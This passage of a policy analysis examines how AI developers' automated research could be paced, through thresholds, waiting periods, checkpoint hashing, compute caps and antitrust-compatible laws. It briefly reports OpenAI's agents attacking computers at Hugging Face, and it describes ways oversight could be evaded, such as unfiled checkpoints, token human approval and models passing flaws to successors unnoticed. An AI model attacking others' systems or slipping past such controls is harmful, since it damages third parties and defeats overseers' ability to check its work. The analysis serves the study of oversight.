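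In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic's own analysis would cover where the company stands under the policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic does not appear to have published the analysis by early December. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss in every risk report whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and the next report is due by February.

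### A yes-or-no question about an uncertain number

Whether Anthropic has reached 2x depends on which quantity has to double. With total acceleration of 1.9x and 80% of the excess due to AI, the AI-attributable part is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72x.

Anthropic's present pace is 1.9 times the old one. Without AI it would be 1.18 times the old one, so the present pace is about 1.6 times (1.9 / 1.18) what it would be without AI. This comparison might be the relevant one, because Anthropic also requires the pace to be double "the rate we'd expect", which could mean the rate it would expect today without AI.

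METR's 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 1.5x to 2.8x. The table shows how high the total would have to be for each quantity to reach 2x if AI's share stays at 80%. The last column gives a rough probability that the total is that high, assuming a median of 1.9x and a log-normal distribution above the median that matches the top of METR's interval.

| Quantity that has to reach 2x | Central value | Total acceleration needed | Rough chance |
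|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace compared with the past pace | 1.9x | 2x | 40% |
| Past pace plus AI's contribution, compared with the past pace | 1.72x | 2.25x | 20% |
| Present pace compared with today's pace without AI | 1.6x | 2.67x | 4% |

These chances are only illustrative, since they leave out METR's doubts about its method and about the 80%. Every total in the third column lies inside the interval, so the measurement is consistent with either answer under all three definitions. People who accept all of METR's numbers could still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

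A threshold therefore needs a rule for who must prove which side of it a developer is on. Suppose the threshold is 2x on total pace, and the developer must show with 90% confidence that it is below that. If the developer's estimate were as uncertain as METR's, its central value could be no higher than about 1.55x. If a regulator instead had to show with 90% confidence that the developer was above the threshold, the central value could reach about 2.3x before any duty began. The burden of proof would then matter more than whether the agreement set the threshold at 1.8x or 2x.

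In its reply to Anthropic's August statement, METR found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The statement and the reply can both be true because they reflect different standards. A company may believe it is probably below a threshold while an outsider finds it plausible that the company is above it. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description for the public.

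Earlier in the year, METR had accepted the conclusion of the February risk report but not the evidence for it. A regulator that placed the burden of proof on developers would have had to reject that report, even though its conclusion was probably right. Such strictness gives developers a reason to collect better evidence before the answer matters, even if it could look pedantic.

Until February, Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it judged that the model had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The present policy has no separate threshold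 for entry-level research, although Anthropic notes that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

Companies can also respond to uncertainty in the opposite way, by changing the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, TheZvi expects a company that crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to modify the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act on a model that is obviously dangerous even if it has not crossed the threshold. This makes the policies better in practice than their worst wording, but it makes them statements of judgment rather than commitments. He wants companies to honor a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count. A vague definition makes this harder to ask, because a company can deny in good faith that it crossed the threshold.

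### Classifying how AI does the research

A threshold can also depend on how a company uses AI in research rather than on how fast it goes. Jackson takes this approach in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. She asks how to tell true recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations of recursive self-improvement call for stronger safeguards.

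Two hypothetical companies are both moving at 1.5x but differ in how closely people oversee the work. At one, agents propose changes to training code and a person reviews each change. At the other, agents choose the training data for the next model, run the training and grade the result, and people see only a summary. Both companies would fall on the same side of a threshold based on pace, but under a classification of configurations the second could face much stricter requirements, because a flawed model there could pass its flaws on to its successor without anyone noticing.

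Anthropic already has one rule of this kind. Its risk reports must cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whatever the company's pace. An embedded evaluator could check such a rule by looking at agents' permissions and the records of what they did, and would not need to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI.

But companies could also dispute how a configuration is classified. A company could again rely on token human approval, or split one autonomous project into many supervised pieces. The classification also does little to address the worry that institutions can't keep up, since Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while people were still directing the work. A threshold on measured pace suits that worry better, but rules about configurations suit the danger of losing control of research, so an agreement meant to deal with both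 would need both kinds of threshold.

### What a shared threshold would need

The companies would first need a common measure. Anthropic's index consists mostly of internal benchmarks that its rivals cannot run. An independent body could maintain a set of secret tests and run them on every developer's unreleased models, dating each model from the end of its training. The companies would also have to decide whether to limit total acceleration or only the part that comes from AI. Total acceleration is the safer choice for a binding rule, because any estimate of AI's part depends on how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

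Whether companies should share a common baseline is a question of fairness. Suppose one company used to gain 20 points a year and another 10. If each may double its own past pace, the faster company may gain 40 points a year and the slower one only 20, so the rule preserves the leader's advantage. A single limit of 30 points would avoid this, but it would let the slower company triple its past pace. Companies that are behind will prefer the single limit, and the leader will prefer its own baseline.

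There is a good case for making developers show that they are below the line, because they hold the evidence and decide what to release. But a careful company with noisy data might then face duties it doesn't deserve. That is tolerable if crossing the line brings closer inspection, but much less so if it stops research. An agreement could therefore require inspections when a developer cannot rule out having crossed the line, and a slowdown only when an evaluator finds that it probably has.

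Someone other than the developer should judge whether it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic accepts this in principle. It writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and which cases are adequate, and it suggests that independent auditors could begin with voluntary reviews. Such a judge would need access to the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report, and the power to announce that a company has crossed a threshold even if the company objects. Crossing it would also need to have the same consequence for every company. If one had to stop while another only had to commission a review, a shared threshold would do little to slow frontier development.

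## Waiting periods for new models

A waiting period would apply to frontier developers regardless of their pace, so nobody would first have to determine whether progress had passed 2x. Under a law Amodei proposed on 30 November, developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to enhance future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Häggström (2026) reprints the key passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that Amodei would allow only narrow exceptions, for safety and alignment testing.

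Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. According to ot.gr (2026), he also expects it to keep people active in AI development and give them time for longer safety tests. Slowing the self-improvement loop and studying each model before it helps build the next are separate aims, and a wait may achieve one better than the other.

He presents the wait as a way to draw a line between routine uses of AI in research and full RSI. But unless another rule forbade full RSI, the same model could build its successor with no human involvement once the 90 days were over. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, makes a similar objection in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, saying that the industry could still get dangerously close to full RSI and that progress could still accelerate dramatically.

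Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that safety and security work may continue, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei argues that even 14 days prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one.

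### Why a wait is easier to check than a rate

According to TheZvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people can keep control of AI only if something caps the rate of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set or implement a cap. Even METR, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration.

An evaluator checking a waiting period needs to know when training ended and when staff first used the model for capability research. The evaluator also needs enough access to the company's records to see which model did which work. Nobody has to agree on a baseline or estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI.

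*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), from earlier in November, makes a more detailed proposal. During training, the developer would regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and send an auditor a hash of each one to fix the date its waiting period starts. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from it, so the auditor can identify the model without receiving it. Staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. Developers would have a reason to send each hash promptly, because sending it late would only postpone the day they may use the model.

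A hash can't show that a company has filed everything, though. If staff secretly used an unfiled checkpoint, only the records of what ran on the company's computers would reveal it. A waiting period therefore still needs an evaluator with inside access, but the evaluator would be looking for a forbidden act rather than estimating a trend.

### What a law would have to define

Amodei's waiting period starts after training, but it is not obvious when training ends. A model is first trained for a long time on large amounts of data, then goes through further stages such as reinforcement learning, and the company may keep adjusting it after staff start using it. If the waiting period started only after the last stage, a company could spend months doing research with an unfinished model. The draft by annawang prevents this by covering checkpoints from every stage of training.

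The law would also have to state which models count. Anthropic's trial covers any model that advances the frontier, whereas Amodei's proposed law covers only those with significantly greater capabilities. A law could use size instead. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, would apply its proposed safety rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. These figures are easy to check, but a company can use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The copy may keep much of the original's ability while using far less computation.

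A test based on capability has a different weakness, because a developer could advance in steps too small to count. Suppose a gain of 3 points on an index makes a model "significantly" more capable, and a developer trains a series of models that each gain 2 points. If evaluators compare each model with its predecessor, none ever has to wait. The draft by annawang instead compares each model with the last one that completed a wait, so the second model in the series, 4 points ahead, would have to wait.

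"Capability work" is probably the hardest term to define. Anthropic's trial excludes research *aimed at* improving future models, while under Amodei's proposed law a new model could not be *used to enhance* them. Suppose an engineer has a new model repair the software that monitors research agents, and the repair also makes training runs crash less often. A rule about purpose would allow the repair, but a rule about effects might not. Either rule should cover using a new model to write training data for an older one or grade its answers, since this directly improves the older model.

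Banning every internal use except safety testing, as annawang proposes, would make the boundary much easier to audit. It would also keep the security team from using the company's best model until its waiting period ended. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Parekh says the company's own models did much of the finding. The draft has an emergency exception, but only for one named checkpoint and one specific incident.

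The parties would have to decide whether altering a model restarts its waiting period. Suppose testers find a flaw on day 50 of a 60-day wait, and the developer fixes it with a little extra training (fine-tuning). The repaired model has a new hash, so it could be treated as a new model. If it must wait another 60 days, the developer has a reason to keep the flawed version, which it could use in 10 days. But if fine-tuning never restarts the wait, a developer could file a weak checkpoint early and add most of the capability later. As a compromise, an altered version could keep the original's filing date only if an evaluator confirms that it is no more capable. The same rule could apply to distilled copies, so that a company couldn't use a copy while the original was still waiting.

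### How much delay a wait brings

Suppose each generation of models would take 120 days to develop at the starting speed of research, and each new model doubles that speed. Without a waiting period, the first generation takes 120 days, the second 60, the third 30 and the fourth 15, so the fourth is finished on day 225.

If each new model must wait 90 days while older models keep working, the first model is finished on day 120 but can't help until day 210. By then the older system has done 90 of the 120 days' work on the second generation. The first model does the remaining 30 at double speed, so the second model is finished on day 225. The third follows on day 285 and the fourth on day 330.

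| Rule | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Day 120 | Day 180 | Day 210 | Day 225 |
| 14 days, older models keep working | Day 120 | Day 187 | Day 224 | Day 246 |
| 60 days, older models keep working | Day 120 | Day 210 | Day 270 | Day 300 |
| 90 days, older models keep working | Day 120 | Day 225 | Day 285 | Day 330 |
| 90 days, no work on the next generation | Day 120 | Day 270 | Day 390 | Day 495 |

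Three 90-day waits delay the fourth model by only 105 days, because research continues during each wait. The intervals also keep shrinking, from 120 days to 105, 60 and 45. If the pattern continued, the fifth model would come 30 days after the fourth, and the sixth about 22 days after that. The wait does prevent the most extreme outcome, in which the invented loop runs through infinitely many generations by day 240. It keeps the number of generations finite because the models doing research on any given day are at least 90 days old.

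With a wait of 14 days, the intervals are 120, 67, 37 and 22 days, and the fourth model arrives only three weeks later than it would without the wait. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks such a wait would effectively limit the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement. In this example, the wait limits it only in that no model helps with its successor on its first day.

The last row of the table shows a much stricter rule, under which nobody may start on the next generation until the wait is over. Each generation then takes at least 90 days however fast the AI becomes, so there can be at most about four a year, or about six with a 60-day wait. But the rule would stop people and older models, as well as the new model, from working on the next generation. Companies could also keep collecting ideas during the wait and apply them all at once afterwards. For this reason annawang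 prefers not to block further training, and adds that blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

Critics have estimated the delay in similar ways. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach a point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. He calls his assumptions optimistic because one of them is that nothing progresses during the waits.

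In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) consider a waiting period during which research can continue with the best model already in use. They tested the proposal with the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model of how quickly AI might advance to superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because the model already in use is only slightly less capable than the one being held back.

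These numbers depend on a forecasting model that could easily be wrong, but they show a gap in Amodei's case. He has argued for an extra year or two, and a 126-day delay is only about a third of a year. Between Gould and Bostock's results for 14-day and 60-day waits, each extra day of waiting adds an average of about 1.9 days of delay. If longer waits added no more than that per day, a one-year delay would require a wait of at least six months. The AI Futures Project itself wants far more time than this. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes on the group's behalf that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

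The wait is better at giving people time with each model than at slowing the whole loop. In the example, testers get 90 days with every model, even though the loop slows by much less. But as the intervals between models shrink, testers have to study more models at once, so a fixed staff can give each one less attention. When the sixth model is finished, around day 383, the fourth and fifth are still waiting.

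### Objections to a fixed wait

A company might train one model continuously instead of producing distinct generations. The stricter rule would then have little effect, since no next generation would ever start. The looser rule would still work if regulators defined it by age. If the developer filed a checkpoint every day, a 90-day-old checkpoint would become available every day. The AI Futures Project has suggested an age rule with a much longer limit, under which only AI trained at least nine months ago could take part in AI research. Under a limit of 270 days, the second and third models in the example would each take the full 120 days, and acceleration would begin only with the fourth.

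Continuous training creates another loophole. If a reinforcement learning task is to speed up real training software, the company can keep the faster software, and the unfinished model has helped build its successor without anyone having "used" it. The draft by annawang does not count training a model's own weights as internal use, so it would need another rule on what the company may keep from training tasks.

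Safety research causes a similar problem. In April, Anthropic had its agents work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. This question matters for safety, but a good solution could also help a company train more capable models. Even a safety test can produce useful research, since the obvious way to test whether a model can automate AI research is to have it do some. Evaluators could require the company to lock away the results until the wait ended, but staff who had read them would still remember the ideas. Banning such work would be worse, because the wait is meant to give people time to study the danger. It seems better to allow it in isolated projects that an embedded evaluator has approved in advance.

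A wait limits how soon a model can help with research, but not how much it can help afterwards. If each new model in the example made research four times as fast instead of twice as fast, the fourth model would be finished on about day 278 despite a 90-day wait. Once that model could help, research would be 256 times as fast as at the start, compared with 16 times in the original example. A company could get a smaller gain by running more copies of a model that has already completed its wait. Limiting such gains would require a measure of capability or a limit on computing power.

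The length of the wait is hard to defend, because Amodei has not published a derivation of the 60 to 90 days. It could be based on the time needed to find faults. Suppose a dangerous behavior appears at random, on average once in 60 days of testing. The chance of seeing it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/60), which is 21% for 14 days, 63% for 60 days and 78% for 90. A 95% chance would take about 180 days. Testing many copies in parallel would shorten this, but not for faults that need time to develop. In a draft proposal, annawang lists swarms of agents, long tasks and memory as sources of problems that short tests tend to miss, and suggests starting the wait at 10 days and perhaps raising it to 90.

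The effect of a waiting period also depends on how often a company finishes a model. Anthropic completed three unreleased frontier models between July and October. A 14-day wait is shorter than the usual gap between them, so each model could help with most of the work on the next. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, one or two newer models would often be on hold while staff worked with one from the previous generation. The proposed law would therefore change Anthropic's research much more than the company's own trial does. If progress kept accelerating, a fixed wait would cover larger and larger gains in capability, which is a reason to let an agency change its length.

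### Other ways to limit automated research

Some writers would tie a model's internal use to its public release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's wait but would require developers to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He expects this to help researchers improve alignment step by step. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let companies use only publicly released models in their own research. This would also keep outsiders from falling behind on what companies have.

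A release date is easy to observe. Using METR's data, Brinton finds that Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one from late February to late September. At an illustrative 30 points a year, that is about 60 days of progress, so the rule would hold research back by roughly as much as the lower end of Amodei's range. He accepts that the rule would not be enough on its own. It would also pressure a company to release a model it considers dangerous. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse, and under this rule the pause would keep those models out of its research too. During the wait, rivals could use a released model in their own research unless the law also banned that.

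A cap on computing power for automated research would limit how much AI labor a company could use. It could cover the chips that run the research agents, the chips that run their experiments, or both. Unlike a waiting period, it would restrain a company that ran millions of copies of an old model. But the cap would have to be very low. Chan and colleagues think OpenAI's chips could run 20 million AI researchers, so limiting the company to 1% of that would still leave 200,000. If better software tripled what the same chips could do each year, the cap would allow 600,000 a year later, so a regulator would have to keep lowering it.

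The same chips serve customers, run experiments and train models, so outside measurements such as a data center's electricity use wouldn't show whether a company was obeying a cap on automated research. An embedded evaluator could check the records of each computing job, but would have to decide which jobs counted as automated research, from a programmer asking an AI model for help with one function to an agent working alone for a week. A cap that covered only fully autonomous jobs would avoid restricting ordinary assistants, but it would encourage companies to add a person to every job in name only.

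Requiring human approval for each experiment addresses that weakness more directly, because it limits research to what people can review. If each experiment needs 20 minutes of a person's attention, one reviewer can approve 24 in an eight-hour day and 100 reviewers can approve 2,400, however fast the agents are. If each review takes 20 seconds, the same 100 reviewers can approve 144,000. An evaluator can see from the records how long each approval took, but will find it much harder to tell whether the reviewer understood the experiment. Reviewers may also rely on summaries that the AI wrote.

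Instead of a waiting period, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, Reece reports. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei has also suggested checkpoints. A model that reached a certain capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. Either rule could stop a dangerous model that a 90-day wait would only delay. Both need tests of capability and safety that all parties trust, while a wait can begin before those tests exist.

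A waiting period is best combined with human approval of the research a new model does, which would still be required after the wait ends. Testers would have the 60 or 90 days to learn how the model behaves, and reviewers could use the results to decide which research to let it do. A law that also forbade any model to design and train its successor without human approval would ban full RSI, which a waiting period alone only postpones.

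## Agreement between companies and their own government

Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic, which can end it at any time. A country's frontier developers could all agree on a common limit among themselves, they could all promise the government to observe one, or the legislature could impose one on them.

| Route | Who sets the number | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
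| Agreement among companies | The companies | The companies, any of which can leave | The others publicize the breach or stop complying |
| Voluntary accord with government | Companies and officials | Either side, at any time | Bad publicity and the loss of official goodwill |
| Law | The legislature, or an agency it empowers | The legislature or the agency | Fines, orders to stop work or prison, depending on the law |

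An agreement among companies needs no vote in Congress, so it could take effect soonest. In the United States, however, it might be illegal.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering a joint slowdown, explains that courts apply one of two tests. Some agreements, including those between rivals to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts do not consider their effects. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

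Suppose four developers that each gain 30 index points a year agree to gain no more than 15. Their customers would get less improvement than competition would have given them, much as drivers would get less gasoline if four oil companies agreed to halve production. Holland & Knight thinks even a compelling safety justification would be unlikely to save the agreement if a court decided its only purpose was to restrict output.

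In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense from an association that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they said that competing on speed makes AI dangerous. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably stops agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

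Other lawyers are more optimistic. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. He also thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. This doctrine allows a restriction that rivals reasonably need for a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that developers had created a problem for themselves by talking about slowing down. He said they could have emphasized joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as only a consequence.

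Holland & Knight likewise expects a court to view companies more favorably if they invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. But supporters of pacing want to replace those separate timetables. Anthropic's own willingness to slow down depends on mutual restraint, which an agreement that leaves each company to decide alone does not provide.

A joint testing protocol might achieve more. Developers could agree that no new model may do research until it has passed certain safety tests. Any delay would then depend on the tests rather than on an agreed rate. This could still restrict competition. In *The "Safety" Cartel*, the newsletter writer aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model reaches the market.

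According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. Developers could run a similar risk if they agreed to wait exactly 14 days and a cautious company then felt unable to wait 60. They could reduce this risk by agreeing on a minimum wait and leaving everyone free to wait longer.

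The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress. The allegation may fail, but private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. Fear of such a claim could also discourage cooperation that is legal.

### What an exemption, guidance or a government rule would change

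Amodei has asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which OpenAI had been doing for several weeks. He may be right about discussions, but an agreement to limit the pace of development carries much more antitrust risk.

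Only Congress can create a new exemption from antitrust law. An exemption that covered a slowdown could protect developers from suits by the government and private plaintiffs, but it could also shelter a cartel that claimed to be acting for safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that incumbents would use it to keep out challengers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him alongside two former officials, Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department. Khan thought existing laws could deal with dangerous products, and Kanter said that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption.

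**Agency guidance.** The agencies could instead explain which kinds of cooperation they don't intend to challenge. The Justice Department can also do this for a single plan in a business-review letter. Most antitrust experts on a panel assembled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.

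Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, although Mondaq says courts may find it persuasive. Companies often cite a 2014 statement that allows them to share information about cyber threats, but it deals with technical information and may not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still working on an update. Aicentral mentions a proposal to protect research collaborations with a market share below 25%, but the combined share of the leading AI developers would almost certainly be higher.

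Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, though Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. Developers can therefore exchange incident reports or run joint tests at fairly low legal risk, but an agreement to limit the pace of development remains legally difficult.

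A limit set by the government largely avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that each obey a law have not made an agreement with one another. Companies may also lobby for such a limit together, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for laws that reduce competition. Rivals who might break antitrust law by privately agreeing on a 90-day wait could therefore jointly ask Congress to impose one.

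Informal approval from officials gives companies much less protection. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had known about and approved their scheme to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of controls:

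1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
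4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

None of these layers limits the pace, so a company could follow all four and still double its rate of progress. Monitoring during training would produce some of the data that a limit needs, but no layer requires a company to share those data with its rivals or the government. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so an outsider might be unable to compare two companies' audits.

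Amodei writes in his November essay that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. The two are only partly similar, because an auditor can test a company's controls without the continuing, employee-like access that Amodei wants evaluators to have.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They could discuss pace at those meetings, but after *Socony-Vacuum* they couldn't count on the president's signature to protect them from antitrust liability if they agreed to slow down. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* quotes Trump as seeing "tremendous self-policing". However, The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a line from the accord saying that it may eventually make sense to turn the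 steps into laws or regulations.

### Three proposals for a law

Amodei's November essay contains an outline for legislation rather than a bill. As Common Dreams summarizes them, his five principles would require:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent safety tests, with a government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators
- a waiting period before a powerful new model can help to build its successors
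- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further.

The last two are the most relevant to pace, but neither sets a rate such as 15 points a year. The waiting period would be a set number of days, which a qualified agency could increase. The fifth principle resembles the standard that ties progress to safety. Its strictness would depend on who writes the thresholds and who decides whether a model has met them.

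Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July with four cosponsors. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the bill would require audits and assessments based on a company's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organizations to assess companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

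That power would let the government stop a company in an emergency, but it is a poor way to control pace. A company that had doubled its speed might worry officials greatly without posing a danger they could call imminent. In the earlier example of accelerating research, progress went from 2x to almost 8x in about a year, so officials who waited for an imminent risk could lose most of the time in which a slowdown would help.

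The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need the department's approval before deployment. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

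The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, also describes a "corporate death penalty". In it, Casar says the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". This comes close to a ban on full RSI, and it could take effect long before anyone built a superintelligence. Courts or officials would still have to decide whether AI was replacing researchers or only assisting them.

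The definition of superintelligence creates a similar difficulty. The announcement covers AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary quoted by WLRN covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, a threshold that AI would have reached sooner. Under either wording, developers would need to know before training a model whether it might meet the definition.

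| | Amodei's principles | Frontier Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form in early December | Outline | Bill introduced in July | Bill introduced in September |
| Effect on pace | Waiting period and safety thresholds | None, unless the government suspends or restricts development | Pause until rules exist, then federal approval |
| Who would decide | A qualified agency could extend the wait | Commerce secretary | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
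| Main sanction | Government blocks unsafe models | Suspension, civil or criminal penalties | Prison and the "corporate death penalty" |

### Prospects after the midterm elections

None of these proposals has become law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats will take control of the House and the Senate in January. Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill. Any bill still pending when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

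Control of Congress won't be enough by itself, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Amodei's principles have so far met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. A narrower bill with sponsors from both parties, such as the Frontier Act, probably has a better chance than a ban.

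The frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois don't limit how fast capability may rise, and neither does the European Union's AI Act. Amodei describes the state laws as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported them because they make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. The AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the models against theft, as well as report serious incidents. Some of the disclosures these laws require could help a regulator measure how fast capability is rising.

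### Supporters, doubters and those who want more

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei's September call for a slower pace, WLRN reports. Their support matters because they lead three of Anthropic's main competitors. But they endorsed a general aim and have not since agreed on a measure, rate or waiting period.

Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and using the request for an exemption as a pretext to build a cartel, according to Clubic. A long pause could ruin the leading companies and a costly licensing system could entrench them, so each objection applies to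 some possible laws, though hardly to the same one.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has said that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behavior, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. That incentive is strongest when the customer suffers the harm, and weaker when a model attacks somebody else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, or when a company uses a model only for its own research. Zuckerberg welcomed the White House Accord, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang also signed, but neither man accepted a limit on pace by doing so.

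Some Democrats think slowing down is not enough. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) takes its title from Representative Ro Khanna's reply to Amodei in September. Khanna wants to stop self-improving AI and impose civil liability and criminal penalties on developers whose systems do illegal things. Representative Ted Lieu welcomed evaluators but asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents. Casar replied to the November essay that "laws are better" than blog posts.

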